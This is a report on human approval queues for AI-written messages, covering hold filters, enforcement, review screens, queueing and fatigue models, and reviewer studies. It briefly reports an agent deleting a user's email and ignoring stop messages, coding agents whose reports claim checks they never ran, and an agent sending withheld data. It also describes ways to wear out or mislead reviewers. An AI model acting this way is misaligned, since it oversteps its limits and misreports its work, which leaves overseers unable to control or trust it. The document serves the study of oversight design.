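# Human Review Queues for AI-Generated Messages: Reasons, Reviewer Burden and Accountability

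## How AI-generated messages are held for human review

A human review queue is a list of AI outputs that software holds until a person decides on them. Companies set up these queues where a language model writes in their name, such as in replies to customers, sales emails or posts in a shared chat channel. A reviewer reads each message before it is sent and can approve, edit or reject it. Contact centres also hold messages from human employees. In NICE's *Handle Approval Requests in Agent*, a guide to contact-centre software, the approver opens a pending message and reads it alongside the conversation and any notes from its writer. Approval steps are now the usual safeguard for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems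 in real use, from companies and open-source communities, and found that 15 prompt a person to approve individual actions while the agent works.

### A refund request, from draft to decision

For a small demonstration in *Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, Perera built an email agent for a support inbox and sent it three emails from a customer's mailbox: an everyday question, a demand for a refund and a request for a permanent fee waiver. A language model drafted a reply to each and set four true-or-false flags, covering sensitive topics, new recipients, outside recipients and promises the business could not take back. A dozen lines of ordinary code then checked the flags and compared the recipient's address with a list of known contacts. If the address was on the list and the model had raised no flag, the code sent the reply at once. Otherwise, it saved the reply as an unsent draft and put it in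 the review queue with a hold reason, a short explanation of why it was held.

The system answered the everyday question automatically. The refund reply went into the queue as pending, with the hold reason "touches a sensitive topic". The model's draft was a polite note that somebody would need to look at the account, and it committed the business to nothing. The reviewer replaced it with the actual decision, telling the customer that a refund for the last three months had gone through and would show up within five business days. Saving the edit did not send the reply, which stayed pending until the reviewer approved it with a separate command. The queue therefore ensured that a person made the promise of money. If the model had promised the refund itself, its flag for irreversible promises should have added a second hold reason. The reviewer rejected the fee-waiver reply, which deleted the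 draft and left only a log entry.

Perera's drafts wait indefinitely until somebody acts. Many systems add a deadline, after which a message can expire. Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, can pause partway through a refund request for any period of at least one minute. If nobody answers in time, Fin sends the customer a prepared message, ends the automated procedure and escalates the conversation. One code sample in Cloudflare's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, waits seven days before escalating to a manager. Another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after a day. A week may suit an expense claim, but a customer waiting for an answer will have given up long before then. Such delays are one drawback of a long queue.

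### What triggers a hold

A system can use a filter, which is a rule or model that decides which outputs to hold, or it can hold every message. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals* guide, the work assistant Work stops before it sends, posts, changes or deletes anything in a connected service, and the user chooses between "Continue", "Always allow" and "Decline". This avoids the risk of a filter missing a bad message, but the user has to read everything. Choosing "Always allow" reduces the reading by removing the check. If the user chooses it for the function that sends email, later emails in that session go out unreviewed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance that such blanket permissions in effect remove human oversight from a whole class of actions, and recommends tying any standing permission to a specific command or resource.

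A written rule, such as Perera's contact list, is more selective. Nylas' *Build an email support agent* has a stricter rule that sends refunds, account changes and legal threats straight to a person, without the model drafting a reply. Rules are predictable, and anyone can see why one was triggered, but they are also literal. A rule that holds every message mentioning money will stop "your invoice for $40 is attached" but miss the promise to pay in "don't worry, we'll cover it".

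Other filters compute a score and hold whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The Nylas code searches a library of help articles for the customer's question and gets a confidence score for the match. If the score is below 0.6, the code flags the email for a person and writes no draft. The score measures how well an article fits the question, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the finished reply is true. A language model can also serve as the filter and give a plain yes or no. In Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that browse the web and handle files, a model reads each proposed action in context and decides whether it needs approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) prints the model's instructions, which list sending an email as an example of an action that needs approval and tell the model to require approval whenever it is unsure. Requiring approval in unsure cases leads to more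 holds but fewer misses.

Unlike the other methods, random sampling selects messages regardless of how risky they look. Amazon's review service for machine-learning outputs, which handles items such as scanned forms rather than messages, lets a customer send human reviewers the forms that lack an important field, as well as a set percentage of all forms, whatever the model's confidence. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* notes that the service closed to new customers in July 2026, but messages can easily be sampled in the same way. Reviewers need a random sample of all messages to learn what a filter let through, because a queue filled by rules or scores contains only the messages that the filter flagged.

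### Approval, veto and the draft somebody asked for

If nobody responds, a message held for approval stays unsent, while a message that someone only has the chance to cancel is sent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this distinction to sort an agent's actions into three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run on their own. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notification and a short window to cancel, 30 seconds in the book's example. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for an explicit decision.

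A veto protects people only if they happen to be watching, and an email is hard to recall. Mistral tells users of Work that the stop button may not stop an action already under way, and that they should treat anything that has reached the outside system as done. Copying a manager on every outgoing email is weaker still, because the manager receives it at the same time as the customer. A queue that rejects or escalates messages when they expire is still an approval queue, but one that sends them at the deadline is a veto with a long window, however its buttons are labelled.

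Messages are also held for different reasons. In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a user tells an early web-browsing agent to email a request for a password reset, and the agent drafts the email and asks whether to send it. Nothing about the draft is suspicious, and the user, who requested it a minute earlier, can check it against what they intended. Perera's refund reply, however, went to a reviewer who had not requested it, because a check had flagged it. That reviewer has to judge the reply against company policy and the facts of the account, using the hold reason as a clue to what might be wrong. Products often put both kinds of message under one label, such as "needs approval", which makes their figures hard to compare. A user who approves nearly every email they requested may be checking carefully, but a reviewer who approves nearly every message in a queue of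 suspect ones would be more worrying.

### Why the sending system has to enforce the hold

The easiest way to have messages held for review is to write "check with me before sending" into the agent's instructions. In February 2026, a similar instruction failed for Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta and whose account Willison (2026) reproduces. She had told her agent, built on the OpenClaw software, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long history to fit within what the model can process at once. The condensed history left out her instruction. The agent began deleting email and continued despite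 several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer it was running on.

Training a model to ask before acting helps, but doesn't guarantee that it always will. OpenAI trained Operator to request confirmation before consequential steps, and on 607 test tasks it did so in 92% of the cases that called for it. Before any such safeguards, Operator had made 13 errors in 100 trial tasks, including an email to the wrong recipient. These figures date from January 2025, and newer models may well do better. But an instruction or a trained habit still relies on the model to decide when to pause, even though the pause is meant to catch that model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues make this point about the plain-language rule files that many agents rely on, which they compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

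The alternative is to remove the agent's ability to send. *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?*, from AgentMail, the email service that Perera's demonstration runs on, says a draft counts as an approval step only if the agent cannot send by itself. The service issues access keys with separate permissions, so the agent's key can create drafts, but only the key behind the reviewer's approve button can send them. Even if the agent forgets its instructions or follows a hostile one hidden in an incoming email, it still cannot send the message. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, likewise says that the surrounding program enforces the permission rules and that nothing written in a prompt changes them.

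This kind of enforcement secures only the messages that the filter has already picked out. In Perera's run, the customer was a known contact, and the only reason printed for holding the refund reply was its sensitive topic, which the drafting model had flagged itself. The code would not have let the model lift that hold, but the reply would not have been held at all if the model had failed to flag it.

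### Approving these words to this person

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if it is tied to exactly the action that then takes place. They borrow this standard from online payments. Under the European rules in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code is void. The equivalent details for a message are its full text, every recipient, including those on hidden copy, and the attachments.

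Sending a stored draft, as Perera's approve command does, mostly ensures that the recipient gets the text the reviewer approved, because the model cannot generate a new reply after approval. But the command finds the draft by its identification number, which stays the same if the words change. AgentMail suggests letting an agent update drafts that need revision, so a draft could change after the reviewer reads it and before they approve it. In the sales software Lightfield, a later automated run can replace a pending draft with a new one, according to Lightfield's *How For review works*. Neither feature is a fault in itself, but both mean that a careful system should record the text the reviewer saw and refuse to send anything else. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a strict version for agent actions in general, in which an approval works once and lapses if the target or a value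 changes.

### What the reviewer's screen can contain

At a minimum, the reviewer needs to see the full message and recipient. Perera's queue command prints only the first 160 characters of each draft, but approving a draft sends all of it. The command also leaves out the customer's original email, which the reviewer needs to tell whether the reply answers the question. Fin gives the reviewer recent messages from the conversation, the decision to be made, and the fields to fill in, such as a yes-or-no "Approved" and a space for a rejection reason.

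The hold reason comes next. It states why a message was stopped, which is easily confused with why it was written. Lightfield shows the draft, the customer records it concerns, a link to the automated run behind it and a note on why the run produced it. A note such as "the customer asked about a refund" leads the reviewer to check different things than a hold reason such as "this reply promises money to a new contact".

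Source evidence, such as the refund policy or the order record, helps the reviewer check a claim without researching it from scratch. HubSpot's *Run agents and review output* describes an inbox where the reader can open both a list of sources and the agent's reasoning steps. The sources are more useful for checking, since the reasoning is more text from the model under review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the message alone could mislead a reviewer. A user lets an agent send an outside auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name gives no sign of a problem, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold. The paper proposes a review screen that repeats the user's original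 limit word for word, shows the exact file and recipient from the system's own records instead of the agent's description, states the combined consequence in one sentence and links that sentence to the events behind it.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to at least approve or reject a message, and editing matters because many drafts are nearly right. Some reviewers also need a way to pass the message to someone with more authority. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) describes a finance manager who approves a refund from the chat program Slack without being on the support team. Product guides like these show what a reviewer can see and do, but experiments are needed to determine whether these features make people better at catching mistakes.

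### The vocabulary of error

An invented example can define the terms used to measure how well a queue works. Suppose a company's AI writes 1,000 replies in a day and 20 of them should not go out. The base rate, the share of all outputs that should not go out, is 2%. The filter holds 100 replies, of which 15 are bad. The other 85 are false alarms, acceptable messages that the filter held. Queue precision, the share of held messages that deserved to be stopped, is 15%. The reviewer stops or corrects 12 of the 15 bad messages, a catch rate of 80%, and lets the other 88 held messages through, an approval rate of 88%. Even a perfect reviewer would have approved 85%, so it is hard to judge from a high approval rate alone how carefully a reviewer read the messages.

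Automation bias and habituation can both lower the catch rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a reviewer reads a fluent draft stating that customers have 60 days to claim a refund, finds it plausible and does not open the policy, which sets the limit at 30. This can happen with the first message of the day, whereas habituation develops through repetition, as reviewers pay less attention to a recurring prompt that is nearly always harmless. After forty holds for "recipient is not a known contact", all of them new customers, the reviewer approves the forty-first without noticing that the address has a typing error and belongs to a stranger. Forty is a plausible number, since Wang and colleagues observe that a single coding task can set off dozens of approval prompts.

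In the invented example, eight bad replies reached customers in one day. The filter failed to hold five of them, and reviewers approved the other three. Whoever runs such a queue has to decide what to show reviewers so that they approve fewer bad replies, how many messages to send them when most will be harmless, and who is accountable for the bad replies that reviewers approve.

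## Models of error, waiting time and reviewer fatigue

Holding more messages gives reviewers more chances to catch a bad one, but leaves them less time for each. Simple mathematical models show when holding more messages does more harm than good. Few of these models use data from real reviewers, so their numbers are illustrative. The models are more useful for showing what an organisation needs to measure.

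### When holding more messages stops fewer bad ones

Suppose a company's AI writes 10,000 replies a day, of which 100 should not go out. A filter holds 90 of the bad replies and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 good ones. The queue then contains 585 messages, and its precision is about 15%. At one minute each, they take 9.75 hours to read. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad messages they see, they stop 72 and approve 18. With the 10 that the filter missed, 28 bad replies reach customers.

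After a complaint about one of those 28, the company sets the filter to hold more messages. It now holds 98 of the bad replies, but also 1,980 good ones. The company hires no more reviewers, so they have the same 9.75 hours to check 2,078 messages, or about 17 seconds each. If their catch rate falls to 50%, they stop only 49 bad replies, and nearly twice as many reach customers as before, even though the filter finds more of them.

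| | Original filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages held | 90 | 98 |
| Good messages held | 495 | 1,980 |
| Queue precision | 15% | 5% |
| Reading time per message | 60 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Assumed catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Bad messages stopped | 72 | 49 |
| Bad messages sent | 28 | 51 |

The number of bad messages stopped is the number held multiplied by the catch rate. The looser filter therefore helps only if 98 times the new catch rate is more than 72, the number stopped before, so the break-even catch rate is about 73%. In general, the break-even rate is the old catch rate multiplied by the number of bad messages held before and divided by the number held after. In this example, the catch rate can fall by less than seven percentage points before the change does harm, while the time per message falls by 72%.

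The 50% is an assumption, and experiments would have to measure how quickly people's catch rates really fall. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) offers one plausible curve, in which each extra second of checking removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. If reviewers could find every error given unlimited time, the catch rate would be 1 − e^(−κt), where t is the time spent and κ measures the reviewer's skill at checking. A reviewer who catches 80% in a minute would then catch only 36% in 17 seconds, and would need about 49 seconds to reach the break-even rate. At that pace the looser queue would take nearly three times the original staff time. Real errors vary more in how long they take to find, since a reviewer can spot a wrong name at a glance but has to open the policy to spot a wrong refund period.

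The company could instead hire enough people to keep giving every message a full minute. The looser filter adds 1,493 messages to the queue, of which 8 are bad, so the company would pay for almost 25 more hours of reading a day to stop six or seven more bad replies. Stopping each one would take nearly four hours of work, compared with about eight minutes under the original filter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about reviewing agents' actions. When most actions are harmless, the number of false alarms determines whether people can keep using the queue, so whoever sets the filter's threshold should account for reviewers' time from the start.

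### How long held messages wait

The example involves 9.75 hours of work, but a company that staffs the queue for exactly that long will fall behind because messages arrive unevenly. The reviewer will sometimes have to wait for messages, which leaves less than 9.75 hours for the work itself.

For a single reviewer who takes messages in order, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory:

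mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the reviewer can work, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, c² is 1 and the middle term drops out. In that case, a reviewer who can review 60 messages an hour and receives 50 has a ρ of 5/6, and the mean wait is 5 minutes. At 58 arrivals an hour, the mean wait is 29 minutes.

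The two cases differ little in staffing. With one reviewer on duty at a time, the day's 585 messages arrive at 50 an hour if the company covers the queue for 11.7 hours, and at 58 an hour if it covers it for about 10.1. At 9.75 hours, arrivals equal capacity and the formula gives no finite wait. The formula's waits are long-run averages, and a queue that started empty every morning would not have time to build up to a 29-minute wait, though one that carried unread messages over to the next day would.

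Waits also grow when review times vary more. Suppose 95% of reviews take 30 seconds and the other 5% take ten and a half minutes, perhaps because they involve a disputed refund. The average review still takes one minute, but at 50 arrivals an hour the mean wait rises from 5 minutes to about 14, because every message behind a long case has to wait for it.

Bad messages that are sent can also come back to the same team as complaints. If each takes 15 minutes to fix, the looser filter's 23 additional bad replies add 5.75 hours of work a day. In a general example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI drafts cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. But because 15% of the drafts came back as long repairs, tasks still waited longer than under fully manual work unless the manual team was already at about 76% of its capacity.

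*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) models several reviewers sharing one queue with the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed to plan staffing. The formula gives the probability that a new message finds every reviewer busy. Dividing that probability by the team's spare capacity, in messages per hour, gives the mean wait. If the looser filter's 2,078 messages arrive over 11.7 hours, about 178 arrive each hour. Three reviewers who each handle 60 an hour can only just keep up, and the mean wait is about 24 minutes. A fourth reviewer reduces it to less than half a minute. Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. Five reviewers sharing 250 messages an hour keep the mean wait to about 45 seconds, compared with 5 minutes if each had a separate queue of 50 an hour.

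Besanson concludes that an organisation must choose its staffing and its rule for holding actions together. The rule determines how often actions arrive for review, and when reviewers are close to full capacity, a slightly stricter rule can turn a short wait into a very long one.

### What happens when nobody answers in time

A queue with a deadline also needs a rule for messages that nobody reads in time. Suppose the company loosens its filter but keeps one reviewer on duty for 11.7 hours, who spends a full minute on each message. The reviewer reads 702 of the 2,078 held messages, and the other 1,376 expire. If the reading order is unrelated to risk, about 65 of the expired messages are bad and 1,311 are good.

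If the system sends messages when they expire, the 65 bad ones among them go out unread. Together with the bad replies that the filter or the reviewer missed, about 74 reach customers, compared with 28 before the company changed anything. If the system discards expired messages, only about 9 bad replies reach customers, but it also discards good replies to 1,311 customers.

*SARC*, Besanson's design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, gives every action that needs a person's decision a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo it without growing costs. If no reviewer can respond within that window, the system refuses the action. For example, when an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the system holds it for up to 600 seconds and cancels it if no manager has approved it by then. Besanson objects to allowing actions by default because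 that switches the safeguard off whenever reviewers are overloaded. An organisation that sees many refusals can add reviewers or hold fewer actions, and risky actions stay blocked in the meantime.

Denial works well for purchase orders because anyone who still needs the goods will ask again. But discarding a reply to a customer can do harm, for example if the reply explains how to avoid a late fee. For messages, denial works best when the system rejects the AI's draft but still sends the customer something, such as Fin's prepared message.

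The default can also differ between kinds of message. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a social platform that cannot review every post. For each type of post, the system chooses to keep or remove it, whichever has the lower expected harm, and that decision stands unless a person reviews the post. A company could similarly send order confirmations but discard promises of money when the time for review runs out. This works only if the company can estimate the risk of each type reasonably well, which is hardest for rare types with serious errors.

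### Why a busy reviewer may check less without being tired

Bartolucci and Vivo show that overload can reduce checking even if reviewers never tire. In their model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and decides whether a proper check is worth the time. Checking one draft delays all those behind it, so a longer queue makes each minute of checking more costly. The best policy for the reviewer is to pass without a check any draft whose estimated risk is below

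θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other drafts, κ is again skill at checking, and K is the cost of an error that gets out. Drafts above this threshold also get less time as θ rises.

In one of their calculations, the threshold for checking a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33% when risky drafts become more common. More risky drafts mean more checking, which lengthens the queue, so each check delays more messages. The reviewer then passes drafts with a 30% chance of error that they would have checked in quieter times. Busy periods often bring harder cases too, so reviewers may check less when doing so causes the most damage.

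The 10,000-message example shows how a filter can cause the same problem. The average held message has a 15% chance of being bad under the original filter and a 5% chance under the looser one. A reviewer with an 11% threshold who cannot tell the messages apart would check every message in the first queue and none in the second. A specific hold reason could help the reviewer find the risky messages. Telling reviewers to be more careful would not change the value of their time or the quality of the queue.

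### Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds fatigue. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and Turan deliberately included many difficult ones. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk and a language model scores the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system lets an action run if its score is below a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. Each outcome has a cost:

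| Turan's label | Let the action run | Send it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If the reviewer never makes a mistake, these penalties favour holding many actions for review. Leaving the middle label aside, a review carries a penalty of 1 and a missed bad action a penalty of 50, so a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad action is above 2%. Turan's scoring could not separate the difficult actions well enough to rule out a chance that high. To let no dangerous action through, the system had to hold nearly every safe one as well. Under the same penalties, the 1,493 messages added by the looser message filter would not be worth reviewing, even with a tireless reviewer, because only about 0.5% of them are bad. Turan chose the penalties, however, and a company whose worst message could do far more harm than 50 false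 alarms would hold more.

Turan then makes the reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depend on how many actions the reviewer has already handled:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. Reliability is 90% at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

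Turan ran the simulation at many thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the system let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them. In all three cases, the fewest got through when the system held well under 100% of the actions for review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to hold | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when holding everything |
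|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the system holds a larger share of actions, safety therefore rises at first, because the system holds more of the dangerous ones, and then falls once the extra reviews wear the reviewer out. Anyone who can trigger many harmless holds could exploit this by tiring the reviewer.

No human reviewer took part, and Turan states that the hump follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If reliability fell only slightly with workload, the best share of actions to review would move towards 100%. The hump also depends on the order in which a lower threshold adds actions to the queue. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five, whereas the system stops none of those it lets run. Safety falls because the added actions are often harmless and take attention away from dangerous ones.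 A filter that ranked actions perfectly would hold all the dangerous ones before any harmless ones, and there would be no reason to lower the threshold beyond that point.

Other simplifications affect the size of the numbers. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, which is too generous, but never recovers during a break. The labels are also one person's judgment. To see how much judgments of risk might differ, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. The personas are a stand-in for human raters, so the score does not measure how much people would disagree.

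The best shares in Turan's results do not apply to messages. About two thirds of the 125 actions are dangerous, while a company's AI might write one bad reply in a hundred. Holding 64% of 10,000 replies would give reviewers thousands of harmless messages to read. The question of how much reviewers can read before they start to miss bad items still applies to messages.

### Deferring to people with limited capacity

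Turan credits both main ideas, that reviewers tire and that review capacity is limited, to earlier research on learning to defer. Researchers in that field train a system to decide which cases to settle itself and which to pass to a person. The basic rule is to pass on a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right. But under this rule, an expert who was better than the model at everything would receive every case.

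Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit how many cases each person can take from a batch, such as a day's work. Their method, DeCCaF, uses past decisions to estimate how likely each person is to be right about each case. It then assigns the whole batch together to minimize the total cost of errors within everyone's limits. They tested it on synthetic bank-account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The simulation does not include fatigue, so an analyst with a limit of 200 cases is as accurate on the last case as on the first.

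*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have received. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines towards a floor. Each case sent to the person affects their accuracy on later ones, so the system has to plan ahead, and it can settle an easy case itself to keep the person fresh for a hard one. The designers also set upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to the person. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, whatever share of the work went to the person. The people were simulated in both training and testing, and their fatigue followed the same kind of curve in both.

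A real reviewer may not follow any such curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, therefore give the system a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right. One of their tests, the closest of these experiments to checking messages, involved classifying tweets as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. With a simulated person whose accuracy steadily declined, the method was right 1.35 percentage points more often than one that ignored time. In image tests using the accuracy curves of three real annotators, removing the record lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from learning each annotator's usual pattern in advance. The record helped more when the simulated person departed from that pattern.

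These methods are hard to apply directly to a message queue for two reasons. They leave out automation bias because they model people who classify each case themselves, whereas a message reviewer sees a finished draft and can simply accept it. They also require data on whether the person was right, but a company may learn that a reviewer approved a bad reply only when the customer complains, and many customers never will. Mou and colleagues also warn that their own method reduces human oversight, because it gives more decisions to the model when the system estimates that a person is tiring. For messages, this means sending more drafts unread or relying on an automated reviewer.

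A system can respond to the length of the queue more easily than to fatigue, because it can count the messages waiting. Lykouris and Weng's system sends a post to reviewers only if the expected harm of leaving it to the automatic decision outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause. The system estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove that the best risk threshold in their model for sending a case to a person rises as the backlog grows. It falls when the AI becomes less reliable, because the same score then implies a greater risk of error. They also identify a limit beyond which no threshold can both keep errors acceptable and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. At that point the organisation needs more reviewers or less AI output.

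Both models treat human review as reliable however long the queue is. Their only reason for holding fewer messages at busy times is to reduce delay. If reviewers also skim or tire, the case is stronger for holding fewer messages and for making that choice openly in the filter's settings. Otherwise each reviewer will decide what to skip, and the log will still record every message as reviewed.

### Capping a reviewer's load

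A review queue can run without a model of fatigue if reviewers' work has a fixed limit. Naito (2026) proposes such a limit in *Flow-by-Flow* for patent offices, courts and academic journals, which face growing numbers of AI-assisted submissions. Naito defines load as the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs. The limit applies to the total time reviewers spend in a period, for example 100 hours a week, and unfinished work waits for the next period.

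Naito proves that such a cap limits review time, but that the backlog grows without limit if the work admitted exceeds the cap on average. With the looser message filter, a cap of 9.75 hours a day and one minute per message, reviewers would read 585 messages a day and leave 1,493 unread. After five days, 7,465 messages would be waiting. By Little's law, the newest message would wait almost 13 days (7,465 divided by 585). A cap therefore has to be combined with a stricter filter or a rule for discarding messages.

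A cap on hours does not prevent rushing either. In the original example, reviewers spent 9.75 hours under both filters, and the harm came from the fall in review time to 17 seconds per message. Naito deals with this by counting a submission as finished only when someone has reviewed it to a required depth, though an organisation would still need a way to check that depth. Alves and colleagues instead cap the number of cases, which leaves a predictable amount of time for each one on an ordinary day but too little when most cases are difficult. An organisation could limit both the messages and the hours in a shift.

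Naito recommends that the organisation use its own records to set the cap. For each type of task, it would plot daily workload against errors such as wrong approvals, and set the cap safely below the workload at which errors begin to rise. It would then test reviewers regularly with planted errors to see whether they had started to miss more. Such measurements would replace the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume, but they can mislead if busy days also bring harder messages, which would cause some of the additional errors.

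Hiring more reviewers may only delay overload. Naito calculates that if load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays it by only 2.6 years. Unlike a patent office, a company that reviews its own AI's messages can also slow down the source. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the organisation can slow its agents down, pause those doing low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. For the company with 10,000 replies a day, that could mean pausing the AI's sales emails until reviewers have caught up with the refund replies.

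## Experiments on what reviewers are shown

In the queueing models, a reviewer's skill at checking is fixed, but the review screen can change it. A hold reason that points to the doubtful sentence and the policy it breaks may let a reviewer find an error in ten seconds instead of a minute. But the reviewer may also read the reason and only skim the message. Wang and colleagues list the amount of information on screen as one of six choices in designing approval prompts. Researchers have tested several versions of that choice, mostly with agents' actions, factual claims and social media posts, so their results apply to messages only by analogy.

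### The parts of a hold reason

Suppose a customer wants to return headphones that arrived 45 days ago, and the company's AI drafts this reply: "You have 60 days to return your headphones, so we'll refund your $240. Your replacement charger will arrive on Friday." The company accepts returns for only 30 days. A filter holds the reply and gives the reviewer a poor hold reason:

> Sensitive topic: refunds. Risk score: 0.82. The assistant has confirmed that this reply follows company policy.

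The reviewer can already see that the reply is about a refund. The score does not point to any sentence, and the assurance comes from the model that made the mistake. A good hold reason for the same reply would give the reviewer something to compare:

> The reply promises a refund ("we'll refund your $240") and gives a return period of 60 days. The refund policy is "Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery," and the order record shows delivery 45 days ago. Sending this reply would commit the company to a refund outside its policy. I have not checked whether a manager has agreed to an exception.

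Between them, the two examples contain six kinds of information, each with its own use and its own way of going wrong.

| Part of the hold reason | What the reviewer can check with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule ("promises a refund") | Whether the rule applies to this reply | Good and bad refund replies trigger the same rule, so reviewers may stop reading it |
| Passage that triggered the hold | Whether the words mean what the filter took them to mean | The reviewer may read only that passage |
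| Filter's score | Very little about this reply, though it helps in deciding which to read first | 0.82 can look like an 82% chance of error when it is not |
| Source evidence | Whether the facts in the reply are right | The source may be out of date or the wrong one |
| Consequence of sending | Whether the company wants that outcome | A wrong summary can sound as certain as a correct one |
| The AI's own justification | What the model was trying to do | The model may repeat its mistake or report a check it never made |

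Approval prompts often leave out the consequences of an action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. In an example based on recent attacks, an agent asks to run an ordinary build command. The prompt shows the command, but not that a malicious component in the project will read the user's private login key. Similarly, a prompt that reads only "Send reply to ticket 4417?" doesn't show that the reply promises money.

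The AI's own justification is the weakest part of what reviewers are shown. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions. Across 5,115 work sessions, the average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. Any summary leaves things out, but some reports were also wrong. One agent wrote that all tests had passed when its log showed only searches through the test files. When agents had departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The researchers also checked by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support in the logs for only 36. If a drafting model writes "I checked the refund policy", the review screen should therefore show the log entry for opening the policy, or indicate that there is none.

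### Showing the consequence of an approval

Hossain and colleagues tested their proposed review screen in a study from November 2026. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchases, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

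The simplest display gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The full log also included the user's original instructions and every earlier step the agent had taken, in chronological order. The consequence display contained the same facts as the full log, but arranged them around a short statement of what the action would do. The volunteer still had to decide whether that broke the instructions.

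| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. However, with the full log, the median decision took more than twice as long, volunteers found the work harder, and they refused slightly more harmless requests.

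The gain from better organisation is much less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence display and 39 of 120 with the full log. After adjusting for the type of task, the length of the agent's work and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the display may have prevented many unsafe approvals or none. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, because decisions were about five seconds faster and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

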